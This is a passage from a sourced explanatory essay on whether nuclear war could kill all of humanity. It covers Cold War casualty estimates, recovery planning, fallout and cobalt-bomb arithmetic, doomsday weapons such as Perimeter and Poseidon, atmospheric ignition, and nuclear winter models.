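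Ellsberg thinks that counting deaths from fire would have doubled the 600 million. That is possible, but it's a rough guess. Much of the 600 million came from fallout in countries where no American bombs would have exploded, so fire could not have doubled those deaths. It also could not have doubled the toll in the Soviet Union without killing practically everyone there. Many of the people killed by fire would otherwise have died of radiation a few weeks later, so the two death counts overlap.

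Some estimates left out radiation as well. A 1969 study for arms control talks counted only blast deaths and noted that the true toll would be higher. Estimates that included fallout assumed a lethal dose that now looks too high for wartime. WHO reported that new research on the Hiroshima survivors pointed to a lower lethal dose, since radiation more easily kills people who are also injured, hungry or ill.

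Most of the official totals also covered only the first 30 days, six months or year, so they left out deaths from starvation in the second winter and later deaths from cancer. They generally excluded countries that took no part in the war, even though many of these depended on food, fuel or fertiliser from countries that did.

No estimate made before the 1980s accounted for smoke cooling the climate, because scientists had not yet recognised the danger. WHO's experts discussed it in 1987 but did not estimate how many people it would kill. The next year, a United Nations panel expected hundreds of millions of deaths from the direct effects of a war and possibly billions from the indirect ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). If the panel was right, the official totals left out most of the deaths that a war would cause.

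All of these omissions make the totals too low, but other assumptions could make them too high. The high American figures in the 1979 study assume that people stay in the cities. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* reproduces part of that study, in which one agency's estimate falls from 100 million deaths to 20 million if Americans evacuate the cities in time and find good protection from fallout. Another agency's estimate falls only to between 40 and 55 million because it assumes worse protection. A government that wanted to make a limited war look tolerable could also choose assumptions that lowered the estimate. Physics Today's *An assessment of the effects of nuclear war* reports that the Office of Technology Assessment had earlier checked some surprisingly low Pentagon figures for such a war and found that they relied on unreasonable assumptions.

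The totals are probably too low for an all-out war, and perhaps far too low as estimates of all the deaths it would cause worldwide.

### Planning for recovery

Officials assumed there would be survivors and planned for them. The 1958 study recommended fallout shelters, public education, and stores of food, medicine and tools spread around the country. It also recommended laws to keep constitutional government going or quickly restore it. In the study's scenario, the vice president and the secretary of the interior were the only leading members of the federal government to survive. State and local governments would run the country at first, and appointed members would replace the dead in Congress.

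Britain made similar plans on a smaller budget. Strath's group accepted that the government could not afford proper shelters for everyone, so households would have to dig trenches or fit out a refuge room and live there for about a week. In *Fall-out from a hydrogen bomb*, Norman Brook (1955), chairman of the Cabinet's Home Defence Committee, asked for regional headquarters that could govern by themselves if they lost contact with London, scattered stocks of food, and enough oil for some months. His colleagues planned on six months of worsening relations and seven days' warning before an attack, but admitted they might get neither.

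The 1958 study estimated that the attack would destroy about 20 percent of American industry and that radiation would close another 60 percent for between two weeks and a year. It expected large parts of the population to live by barter for six to twelve months. Yet the subcommittee thought that the country could eventually return to its earlier standard of living. It reasoned that where the attack destroyed food and housing, it would also kill the people who would have needed them.

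RAND was the best-known institution doing this kind of work. In a table published in 1960, its strategist Herman Kahn estimated that the economy would need ten years to recover from a war that killed 20 million Americans, fifty years if it killed 80 million and a hundred years if it killed 160 million, which was then almost nine Americans in ten. Kahn argued that these outcomes were "tragic but distinguishable", so preparing for the less terrible ones was worthwhile.

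In the 1960s Jack Hirshleifer, an economist who worked at RAND, studied how countries had recovered from earlier disasters, including the bombing of Germany and Japan. He then used the Black Death of the 1340s, which killed a large part of Europe's population within a few years, to test whether losses on that scale make a society collapse. He found that medieval Europe did not collapse. The survivors had more land and equipment per person than before, and the shortage of workers pushed up wages.

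Hirshleifer's case is good evidence that mass death does not by itself make a society collapse, but it provides little evidence about restarting an economy that runs on refineries and power stations. Plague killed people but left their fields, barns and tools intact, while a nuclear war would destroy cities and factories along with their workers. Most medieval Europeans also grew their own food or lived near those who did.

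### Would the plans have worked?

The Office of Technology Assessment described recovery after a nuclear war as a race. Survivors would at first live on the supplies and machines left from before the war. Before the supplies ran out, they would have to raise production enough to cover what they consumed and replace what wore out. If they failed, they would become poorer each year.

Survival depends heavily on how quickly production recovers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that production restarts at 40 percent of what the survivors need. If it rises by 5 percentage points each month, they will need about four months' worth of stored supplies before production catches up. If it rises by only 2 points each month, they will need more than nine months' worth. A country with six months of supplies would survive in the first case but starve in the second.

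The Office of Technology Assessment did not try to predict the outcome of this race and doubted that anyone could. Counting the surviving factories and workers gives too optimistic an estimate, because the lack of one product can stop many undamaged factories. Some damage also causes more damage. At Hiroshima, for example, the blast destroyed fire stations, which allowed fires to spread. Nobody knew what people would use for money, who would feed the refugees, or whether survivors would obey a central plan. The study also doubted that everyone would use the best shelter available, noting that traffic deaths happen because people do not always behave rationally or maintain their machines.

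Officials' own assessments sometimes cast doubt on their plans. The 1958 study found that the country as a whole would have enough food, but that the attack would paralyse transport and only aircraft could deliver the most urgent supplies across contaminated areas. Brook doubted that Britain could rely on ports and inland transport to distribute even enough food for survival. Strath's group feared "total and irretrievable collapse" in the worst contaminated zones, where each household would have to survive alone.

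Doctors were the most pessimistic. In 1983, WHO's expert committee concluded that no health service could prepare to deal systematically with nuclear war, and its member states endorsed that finding, according to the United Nations yearbook for that year. Planners partly agreed, describing the "complete inadequacy" of the remaining medical resources in the 1958 study as one of the gravest problems facing the country.

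These criticisms make recovery look much less likely than the planners hoped, at least in the countries under attack, but they do not make extinction likely. A failed recovery would mean poverty, famine and perhaps the collapse of the United States or the Soviet Union, but people can survive without a functioning state.

### National ruin and human survival

In a July 1961 briefing, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee estimated that 48 to 71 million Americans would die outright in a nuclear war. Kennedy is said to have remarked afterwards, "And we call ourselves the human race." Eisenhower had wanted to limit the destruction of the Soviet Union. He told the National Security Council in 1958 that it would be wrong to require the country's "100 per cent pulverization", since a much smaller attack would already paralyse it.

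But the subcommittee thought that the United States would very probably survive as a nation after the war it described in 1958, and that the Soviet Union and China probably would too, with their governments and economies greatly changed. By 1963 it no longer saw an advantage for either side, and Kennedy concluded that the United States and the Soviet Union had reached a "nuclear stalemate", meaning that neither could win.

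Even the worst national figure in the table, 77 percent of Americans, would leave nearly 50 million people alive in the United States. If 600 million people had died in 1961, about 2.5 billion would have remained worldwide. Doubling the toll to allow for fire would have left nearly 2 billion. Ellsberg thought the plan insane, but he recalls seeing that it would destroy most cities and people in the Northern Hemisphere and not, as far as he knew then, all of humanity.

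The public was more pessimistic than officials. Surveys that WHO reviewed in 1987 found that people in industrialised countries most often thought nuclear war was unlikely in the near future, but expected nobody to survive if it happened. The official estimates don't support the belief that nobody would survive, but they are only weak evidence against it, because officials were comparing the superpowers' losses and almost never asked what would happen to everyone else. They counted deaths from blast and local fallout, which kill mainly in and near the countries under attack, and mostly ignored effects that could spread worldwide.

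## Could fallout or a doomsday bomb have killed everyone?

Fallout can kill people hundreds of kilometres from an explosion, and some of it travels around the world, so it seemed able to reach everyone, unlike blast and fire. Public alarm grew in 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 8 megatons, but it released 15. About six hours later, radioactive ash began to fall on a Japanese fishing boat 145 kilometres away and on the people of Rongelap, an atoll 160 kilometres away. The test contaminated some 18,000 square kilometres of ocean, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* (1975).

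### How fallout forms and decays

A nuclear explosion splits heavy atoms such as uranium into fragments, many of them radioactive. In a surface burst, the fireball touches the ground and sucks up soil and debris. The fragments stick to this material, and the larger grains fall within a day as local fallout, which carries about half of the radioactivity. A bomb that explodes high in the air picks up almost no soil, so its fragments end up on particles too fine to settle quickly. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* (Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, 1986) explains that an air burst therefore produces hardly any local fallout but about twice as much global fallout as a surface burst. The book was part of a large international study for SCOPE, a scientific committee on environmental problems.

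An attacker would usually choose the kind of burst to suit the target. An air burst spreads its blast over more of a city, while a surface burst is better for destroying a buried missile silo.

The main early danger from fallout is gamma radiation, which passes through clothing and thin walls. Fallout contains many kinds of radioactive atoms, and the shortest-lived decay first, so the radiation weakens very quickly at first and then more slowly. A rule of thumb, good for about six months, is that the dose rate falls tenfold each time the time since the explosion increases sevenfold. The table applies it to a very badly contaminated place. (A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation.)

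| Time since the explosion | Dose rate in the open |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 rads an hour |
| 7 hours | 100 rads an hour |
| 49 hours (two days) | 10 rads an hour |
| 343 hours (two weeks) | 1 rad an hour |

A radiation dose of about 450 rads within two days, or about 600 rads over several weeks, is lethal, though smaller doses can kill injured people.

A person who stayed in the open at this place from the first hour onwards would receive about 2,700 rads in two days and 3,400 in two weeks. A basement typically cuts the dose by a factor of 10 to 20, so a person who stayed in one would receive 170 to 340 rads in two weeks, which would cause illness but probably not death.

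This place would still be dangerous after two weeks. The dose rate outdoors would be one rad an hour, or 24 rads a day, and someone who left shelter then and lived outdoors there would receive about 600 more rads by six months after the explosion. Survivors in the worst places would have to move. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the outer part of one bomb's fallout zone would be safe by peacetime standards after two or three years, and the inner part after about ten.

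### How much land could local fallout cover?

In a simple calculation, Pittock and colleagues imagine a 1-Mt bomb that gets all its energy from splitting atoms. If all its radioactive debris came down after exactly an hour and spread out evenly, it could give a lethal dose over about 50,000 square kilometres. On those assumptions, three thousand such bombs would cover all the land on Earth.

But real fallout is lethal over a much smaller area. About half of the radioactivity stays in the air, much of the rest decays before it lands, and the heaviest deposits lie near the explosion, where they far exceed a lethal dose. The lethal area is about 1,300 square kilometres per megaton, or about 720 for a typical large weapon, which gets only half its energy from splitting atoms. If all 15,000 Mt in the world's arsenals in 1987 had exploded on the ground, with no overlap between the lethal areas,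 they would have covered about 7 percent of the world's land.

Pittock and colleagues also estimated the fallout from a more realistic war, with surface bursts totalling 2,500 Mt. People without shelter would receive a lethal dose on 7 to 8 percent of the land in the United States, 4 percent in Europe and 1 to 6 percent in the Soviet Union. These figures could be several times too high or too low. MacCracken, in *The Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, likewise expected potentially lethal local fallout over several percent of the Northern Hemisphere.

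A different choice of targets could do far more damage to one country. In another calculation, an attacker explodes a 1-Mt bomb on the ground at each of about 1,000 American population centres. About 20 percent of the United States, including nearly all of the Northeast, would receive a dose of at least 500 rads within a week. But the Great Plains would mostly escape, as would countries far from the war.

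### The worldwide dose

Global fallout reaches those distant countries, but it is much weaker. Particles in the lower atmosphere come down within about a month, mostly in rain. Particles that reach the stratosphere can stay there for months or years and lose most of their radioactivity before they land.

In 1975 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences studied how a 10,000-Mt war would affect distant countries (National Research Council, *Long-term worldwide effects of multiple nuclear-weapons detonations*). It estimated a much lower worldwide dose than SCOPE did in 1986, though it considered a war almost twice as large. Pittock and colleagues explain that the committee assumed mostly bombs of 1 or 5 Mt, which throw their debris high into the stratosphere. By the 1980s most warheads were smaller, so more of the debris would stay low and fall while still highly radioactive.

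For a 5,300-Mt war in winter, Pittock's group estimated an average of 16 rads per person in the Northern Hemisphere over 50 years. People between 30 and 50 degrees north, the latitudes of most of the United States, southern Europe and much of China, would receive about 33. The Southern Hemisphere would average 0.6. SCOPE-ENUWAR's *Report of Workshop on Radiological Effects of Nuclear War* (1988) restated the northern average as 15 to 20 rads. The average conceals some hotspots, which *Global scale deposition of radioactivity from a large scale exchange* puts at up to 110 rem. (For gamma rays, a rem is practically the same as a rad.)

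| Source of exposure | Dose per person |
|---|---|
| Atmospheric nuclear tests up to 1970, total by 2000 | Less than 0.2 rads |
| 5,300-Mt war, Southern Hemisphere average | 0.6 rads over 50 years |
| 5,300-Mt war, Northern Hemisphere average | 16 rads over 50 years |
| 5,300-Mt war, 30 to 50 degrees north | 33 rads over 50 years |
| Hotspots of global fallout | 40 to 110 rads |
| Lethal dose | 450 rads in two days, or 600 over several weeks |

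The first row is a United Nations committee's estimate, as reported by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Countries had exploded more than 500 Mt in the atmosphere by 1971, and the committee expected this to give the average person as much radiation as two years of natural background. Pittock and colleagues used measurements of how debris from these tests traveled and fell to build their model, though few of the tests took place at the latitudes where a war would probably happen.

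The estimated doses are far below lethal, especially in the Southern Hemisphere. A war would have to be about a thousand times as large, or more than 5 million Mt, to raise the average dose there to 600 rads. Even that figure is too low, because the body can repair some of the damage when a dose arrives slowly.

Many people would still die of cancer. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that a 10,000-Mt war would cause 1.5 to 30 million cancers and cases of genetic damage worldwide over 30 years. Pittock's figures imply a similar number. They total about 70 billion person-rads (the average dose multiplied by the number of people). At the usual modern estimate of about 5 cancer deaths per 100 people for every 100 rads, that would mean about 35 million deaths, or less than 1 percent of the people then alive.

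These calculations mostly leave out radiation from contaminated food, and attacks on nuclear power stations could add long-lived fallout. But even triple the calculated dose at the worst-hit latitudes would be only about 100 rads over 50 years. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it possible that a large war would do irreversible harm to the environment but saw no way to estimate the chance or the scale. That leaves some uncertainty about ecosystems and farming, but it does not make radiation itself a plausible way for a war to kill everyone. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had already called the idea that worldwide fallout would end all life "far-fetched" in 1975.

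### Szilard and the cobalt bomb

All of this concerns weapons that governments built for blast and heat. Could someone build a bomb mainly for its fallout?

*The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950) records a discussion among four scientists on American radio in early 1950, shortly after President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical physics at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, warned that hydrogen bombs would create carbon-14, which stays radioactive for thousands of years. He thought enough bombs might make life impossible. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped persuade the American government to start its wartime atomic project, replied that this would take a very large number of bombs.

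Szilard was more worried about a bomb made dirty on purpose. Most natural elements become radioactive when they absorb neutrons, which a hydrogen bomb produces in large numbers. A builder could choose an element whose radioactive form lasts for years, so the dust would still be dangerous after it spread around the world and settled. Szilard calculated that 50 tons of neutrons, from about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen, would be "plenty to kill everybody". He did not name an element in the broadcast, but the idea became known as the cobalt bomb, after cobalt-60, which loses half its radioactivity every 5.3 years.

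Harrison Brown, the chemist who chaired the discussion, asked whether any nation would kill everyone rather than accept defeat. Szilard did not know, but he thought either superpower might threaten to, and its enemy would not dare ignore the threat. Brown drew the ironic conclusion that killing everyone in the world would be easier than killing only some people, because nobody could be sure the dust would stay over one country.

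Einstein had said two weeks earlier that if the hydrogen bomb worked, it would become technically possible to poison the atmosphere with radioactivity and end all life. Time magazine was skeptical, and titled a report that covered Brown's and Szilard's claims *Hydrogen Hysteria*.

Later that year James Arnold, a chemist at the University of Chicago, checked Szilard's claim in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Arnold found the basic arithmetic sound, but thought such a weapon would take enormous effort and that the dust might not spread evenly enough to kill everyone.

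The idea reached a much larger public through Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957) and its 1959 film adaptation. In the novel, a war with cobalt bombs has killed everyone in the Northern Hemisphere, and people in Melbourne wait for the wind to bring the radiation south. This slow spread is the weakest part of the science, because rain would remove most dust from the lower atmosphere before it could cross the equator. But dust in the stratosphere could cross, and cobalt-60 would lose little of its radioactivity on the way.

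### How much cobalt would it take?

If cobalt-60 were spread evenly over the whole planet, including the oceans, one gram per square kilometre would give a person in the open about 300 rads in the first year. The Earth's surface is 510 million square kilometres, so that dose would require 510 tonnes of cobalt-60, and 600 rads would require about 1,000 tonnes.

This agrees fairly well with Szilard's figure. Each neutron can make at most one atom of cobalt-60, which weighs about 60 times as much as the neutron, so 50 tons of neutrons could make at most 3,000 tons of cobalt-60. Spread evenly, that amount would give well over 1,000 rads in the first year. Szilard's calculation was therefore reasonable given its assumptions. But fusing 500 tons of heavy hydrogen would release at least 10,000 Mt, so the explosions would have been on the scale of a world war.

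The assumptions make the task look much too easy, first because fallout doesn't come down evenly. Pittock and colleagues modelled where debris from a 20-Mt explosion at 40 degrees north would land, and found that the dose near the equator would be only about a twelfth of the global average. If cobalt dust followed the same pattern, giving people there 600 rads would take about 12,000 tonnes instead of 1,000. Wind and rain would also leave some valleys and islands with much less dust than others nearby.

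Shelter raises the amount again. People who live normally and spend part of the day indoors receive about a half to a third of the dose outdoors, according to Pittock's group. Allowing for this brings the total near the equator to roughly 30,000 tonnes, or ten times the most that Szilard's 50 tons of neutrons could produce. For people who could spend most of their time in basements, it would be higher still. (These protection factors are for ordinary fallout, and the gamma rays from cobalt-60 are more penetrating, so the real protection would be somewhat less.)

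Rain would also reduce exposure by washing fallout off roofs and roads and carrying some of it into the soil, which would absorb part of the radiation. Survivors could wash buildings, scrape away topsoil or move somewhere less contaminated.

But cobalt-60 would be much harder to wait out than ordinary fallout. Its radiation takes about 17 years to fall tenfold, and people would have to leave their shelters to farm long before then. They would also take in some of it with their food and water. A long-lived isotope releases its energy slowly, which gives survivors more time to escape or clean up but also keeps contaminated land dangerous for much longer.

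Cobalt bombs are the only case in which radiation might, in principle, have threatened the human species. Building enough of them is physically possible, but a government would have had to set out to kill everyone and build an arsenal at least as large as a superpower's. Even then, the result would have been uncertain. No government is known to have started such a programme.

### Doomsday machines

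Herman Kahn, the RAND strategist, gave the most famous account of why a government might want such a weapon. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he imagined a device buried deep underground that could destroy all human life. A computer would set it off if it detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. No enemy could destroy the device first or doubt that it would work, so in theory it would deter an attack better than any ordinary weapon.

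Kahn called this a Doomsday Machine and used it to show that weapons shouldn't be judged by deterrence alone, because a deterrent also has to be controllable. If a technical fault set the machine off, or an enemy attacked despite the threat, it would kill everyone, including the people it was meant to protect, and nobody could stop it. Kahn reported that almost everyone he discussed the idea with rejected it, except a few scientists and engineers who cared only about maximizing deterrence. He still took the possibility seriously and thought arms control should try to delay such machines from becoming practical.

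Kahn's argument is persuasive about governments that want to survive, but less reassuring about a leader already losing a war, the case Szilard had in mind.

Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, came closest to officially proposing a weapon of planetary scale. In 1954, a few months after Castle Bravo, he told scientific advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission that his laboratory was considering a 10,000 Mt bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who has studied the surviving records, describes the advisers as unimpressed, and nobody built the bomb.

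Even this bomb would not have reached everyone directly. If its blast scaled like that of smaller bombs, it would flatten houses over about 71,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of the Republic of Ireland. The real area would probably be smaller, because such a large explosion would throw much of its energy out of the top of the atmosphere. Fires would spread much further than the blast. The worldwide fallout would probably be comparable to the fallout from a full-scale war, or less if much of the debris rose above the stratosphere, where Pittock and colleagues expect it to add very little to doses on the ground.

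People sometimes describe Perimeter, a real Soviet system known in the West as "Dead Hand", as a doomsday machine. It went into service in 1985. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike might kill them before they could order retaliation, so they could switch Perimeter on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a deep bunker would have authority to launch special rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles. According to the journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but decided to keep people in the system.

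Perimeter could make a war larger or start one by mistake. But it only launches missiles the country already has, so it cannot kill more people than those missiles could.

### Russia's Poseidon torpedo

The weapon now most often called a "doomsday" weapon is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Vladimir Putin announced it in 2018. Nilsen (2026) explains in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* that Russia designed it to cross an ocean and strike coastal targets after the first exchange of a nuclear war. It is reportedly 24 metres long, with a range of 10,000 kilometres and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres, which would make it hard to intercept.

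Russia announced a test of its Poseidon torpedo in October 2025, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (2025) reports. Putin said the torpedo had started its reactor after leaving a submarine and run on it for some time. In July 2026 he said Russia was moving towards finishing Poseidon and putting it on combat duty, according to the state news agency РИА Новости's *Путин рассказал о постановке аппарата "Посейдон" на боевое дежурство* (2026). Three weeks later the *Khabarovsk*, the first of three submarines planned to carry it, went to sea for trials.

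The torpedo is apparently not yet in service. In late October 2026, Russian military experts expected the navy to receive the *Khabarovsk* within one or two years and the first Poseidons to enter service before 2030, according to 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Russian newspaper Izvestia. One expert said Poseidon would destroy everything along an enemy's coast with a tsunami.

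The warhead's explosive power is uncertain. Early Russian reports suggested up to 100 Mt, but The Nightly's *Russia tests nuclear-capable Poseidon super torpedo, Putin says* cites arms control experts who estimate 2 Mt. A document that appeared on Russian television in 2015, supposedly by accident, described using the weapon to contaminate coastal areas for a long time. This led to speculation that the warhead contains cobalt, but no public evidence shows that it does.

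There would also be too few Poseidons to poison the whole planet. The *Khabarovsk* can reportedly carry six, so three such submarines could carry 18. At 2 Mt each, their warheads would total 36 Mt, less than a tenth of what countries exploded in atmospheric tests. At 100 Mt each, they would total 1,800 Mt, about a third of the yield of the war in Pittock's estimates. They could ruin coastal cities and perhaps make ports unusable for years.

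### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Killing everyone with fallout would have taken an enormous number of bombs, but a single bomb would have been enough if a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Oppenheimer's seminar at Berkeley considered this danger in 1942.

Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy, which heats the next layer of air. But hot air loses energy because its fast-moving electrons give off radiation that escapes. The reaction can spread only if fusion adds energy faster than radiation removes it.

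Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report from August 1946. They assumed that nitrogen reacts much more readily than they thought likely. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered. They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6, which they found "disquieting".

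That margin is wider than it sounds because it rests on several pessimistic assumptions. Reaching the necessary temperature would have taken a bomb far larger than any then under consideration. At such temperatures, electrons would also lose energy to light they collided with, which the safety factor of 1.6 did not include. The three physicists concluded that a bomb could not start a chain reaction in the air by this route, but they recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

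The written report came a year after the first atomic test, so the 1945 decision to go ahead relied on earlier, less formal calculations. The report did come before the hydrogen bomb, which would heat the air much more. The physics of ignition was simple enough that Teller and his colleagues could allow a large margin for error, whereas the designers of Castle Bravo, eight years after the report, had to predict an exact yield and got it wrong by almost half.

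## How severe would a nuclear winter be?

Global fallout would be too weak to kill most people far from a nuclear war, but smoke from burning cities could starve them by cooling farmland. The severity depends mainly on how much soot, the black part of smoke, reaches the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Scientists disagree widely about that amount. For the same hypothetical war between India and Pakistan, one group expects the coldest average temperatures in a thousand years, while another expects only small effects that fade within five years.

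### The first studies

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that nuclear weapons would set forests burning for weeks and that the smoke would darken the sky. The following year Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues showed that burning cities, which hold much more fuel than forests, could produce worse and longer-lasting smoke. They called the result nuclear winter. In their model of a 5,000-Mt war, temperatures on land fell to between −15 and −25°C.

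That model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the heat stored in the oceans. Three-dimensional models soon included the oceans, and by 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider were comparing the likely weather to autumn rather than winter. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, a history of the dispute, Ross (2025) finds that the large official studies of the 1980s softened the most extreme predictions of freezing but still projected catastrophic global cooling.

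Other work from those years suggested that the danger could last longer. In 1985 Robert Malone and colleagues added winds and rain to a three-dimensional model and found that sunlight could heat the smoke enough to lift it into the stratosphere before rain washed it out. Interest faded after the Cold War, but several of the original scientists returned to the subject in 2007 with much better models.

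### From burning cities to the stratosphere

The first uncertainty is what the bombs would hit. Studies that predict a severe winter usually assume attacks on cities. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, predicts that military planners would choose more targets outside cities than inside them. A bomb that explodes over a missile silo in open country would set fire to far less material than one that explodes over a city.

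Researchers have measured the fuel in forests and grasslands much better than the fuel in cities. For India and Pakistan, Brian Toon and colleagues estimated urban fuel from population density and data on richer countries, then halved the result because people in poorer countries own less that can burn. Their estimates for the 50 leading targets ranged from 126 to 945 kilograms of fuel per square metre.

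The kind of fire matters as much as the amount of fuel. In a firestorm, many fires merge into a single column of rising hot air, which draws in wind from all sides and carries smoke very high. The evidence comes mostly from the Second World War. Hiroshima, Hamburg and Dresden had firestorms, but Nagasaki did not, probably because of its hilly terrain. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, lists the conditions that American weapons experts drew from these cases:

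- the fire covers at least 1.3 square kilometres
- half the buildings in the area burn at the same time
- there are at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre
- the wind is slower than 3.6 metres per second

Modern cities contain more concrete than wartime Hiroshima did, but also more plastic and fuel oil. Nobody knows how well they would burn after a blast knocked them down.

The share of the fuel that turns into soot is also largely an assumption. Toon pointed out in the abstract of an October 2026 lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), that nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings. (CISAC is a security research centre at Stanford University.)

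Rain soon removes smoke from the lower atmosphere, as it does fallout. To affect the climate for years, smoke has to reach the stratosphere, which begins at about 11 or 12 kilometres over Europe and 16 to 19 kilometres over India. There is good evidence that sunlight can help it rise. In August 2017, forest fires in British Columbia put a few hundred thousand tonnes of smoke about 12 kilometres up. Only a few percent of it was soot, but the soot absorbed enough sunlight to warm the surrounding air by about 7°C, and within a few weeks the smoke had risen above 20 kilometres.

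Estimates of how long a much larger cloud of soot would stay in the stratosphere come from models. The best-observed comparison is the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, whose sulphate particles lasted about a year. Those particles mostly reflect sunlight, so they do not heat the air and rise as soot does.

### Why small differences multiply

A simple product gives the amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere:

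S = A × F × E × H

Here A is the area burned, F is the fuel burned per unit of area, E is the share of that fuel that becomes soot, and H is the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere.

Suppose that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs each burn 13 square kilometres, as the Hiroshima bomb did, for a total of 1,300 square kilometres. At 250 kilograms of fuel per square metre, 325 million tonnes burn. If 2 percent of that becomes soot and 80 percent of the soot rises high enough, the result is 5.2 million tonnes, or 5.2 teragrams (Tg). The inputs are round numbers for illustration, but the result is close to the 5 Tg that many studies assume for a war between India and Pakistan.

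The total would be 1.6 Tg if all four numbers were a quarter lower, and 12.7 Tg, nearly eight times as much, if they were all a quarter higher. Two careful researchers could easily differ by a quarter on each number.

The errors would also tend to go in the same direction. Overestimating F usually leads to overestimating H, because more fuel makes a hotter fire, which lifts its smoke higher.

### A war between the United States and Russia

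*Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) is the most detailed study of a severe nuclear winter. It assumes 150 Tg of soot in the upper atmosphere. That amount comes from an earlier estimate by Toon's group that 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each, used on urban areas, would produce 180 Tg. A 2007 study rounded this down to 150 Tg, and Coupe's team kept the figure so that it could compare results.

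The scenario with thousands of weapons implies about 34,000 tonnes of soot per weapon. That is less than the 50,000 tonnes per bomb in the 5-Tg South Asia scenario, even though the South Asian bombs are much smaller. Presumably this is because there are too few crowded city centres for thousands of weapons to hit.

Coupe's team used the climate model WACCM4, which divides the atmosphere into 66 layers up to a height of 140 kilometres. They compared its results with the 2007 run of an older model, GISS ModelE, which has 23 layers up to 80 kilometres and a coarser grid. In both simulations, the war begins on 15 May and soot enters the atmosphere over the United States and Russia in the following week.

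| Time after the war | What happens in the newer model |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | Soot reaches the Southern Hemisphere |
| First 6 months | Only 30 to 40% of normal sunlight reaches the ground |
| 1 to 2 years | The world is about 9°C colder on average |
| 3 to 4 years | Rain and snow are at their lowest, 58% below normal |
| 6 years | The world is still about 6°C colder |
| 10 years | Sunlight is back to normal |
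| 15 years | The world is still 0.5 to 1°C colder |

The 2007 study found that such a war could cool the world at least as much as the last ice age did at its coldest, 18,000 years ago. Most of this cooling would come within a year, whereas the ice age developed over thousands of years.

Temperatures keep falling after the sky is darkest because the oceans lose heat slowly. They also warm up slowly, and extra sea ice reflects sunlight, so the cold continues after the soot has cleared.

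The cooling varies widely around these averages. Land cools much faster than water, and most of the world's land is in the Northern Hemisphere. North America and Eurasia are at least 20°C colder than normal for up to three summers. In the second summer, average temperatures are below freezing as far south as northern Texas. In Iowa, the nightly minimum rises above freezing only once in the first two years. All of Russia has fewer than 25 frost-free days in a row, and in China only the southeast stays above freezing in summer.

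The Southern Hemisphere gets plenty of soot too, but it is mostly ocean, and both models show relatively mild cooling over the Southern Ocean. (Some places even warm up for a while. Changes in the winds bring mild air from the Atlantic to parts of Scandinavia and the Arctic in the first two winters, although the Arctic stays below freezing.)

Rainfall drops by about 30 percent in the first months, because a colder surface evaporates less water, and it keeps declining for more than three years. The summer monsoon over southern Asia collapses and does not return for at least seven years in the newer model. Parts of the Sahara and the deserts of Australia and southern Africa get more rain than usual, because the tropical rain belts move and weaken.

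The two models differ most on how long the soot lasts. In the newer model, soot particles collide and stick together in larger clumps, which eventually fall out of the air faster. The amount of soot falls to about 37 percent of its starting value in 3.5 years, compared with 4.6 years in the older model. But the clumps block more light while they are in the air than the older model's small particles do, so the first few years are colder.

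This agreement between two rather different models is good evidence about what 150 Tg of soot would do. But both simulations started with that amount already 9 to 13.5 kilometres up, so they didn't test whether a war would produce it. Coupe and colleagues describe their scenario as close to the worst case. They also treated the smoke as pure soot, although real smoke contains other carbon compounds that could shorten its time in the atmosphere.

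### The dispute over India and Pakistan

Most of the argument about the earlier steps concerns a smaller war. In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), Robock, Oman and colleagues modeled 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs dropped on Indian and Pakistani cities, less than 0.03 percent of the explosive power in the world's arsenals. They found cooling and reduced rainfall that lasted for years. In 2014 Michael Mills and colleagues repeated the scenario with a newer model and 5 Tg of soot, and found the coldest surface temperatures in 1,000 years and effects that could last more than two decades. The cooling in such studies is about 1.25°C, far less than with 150 Tg of soot but enough to threaten harvests.

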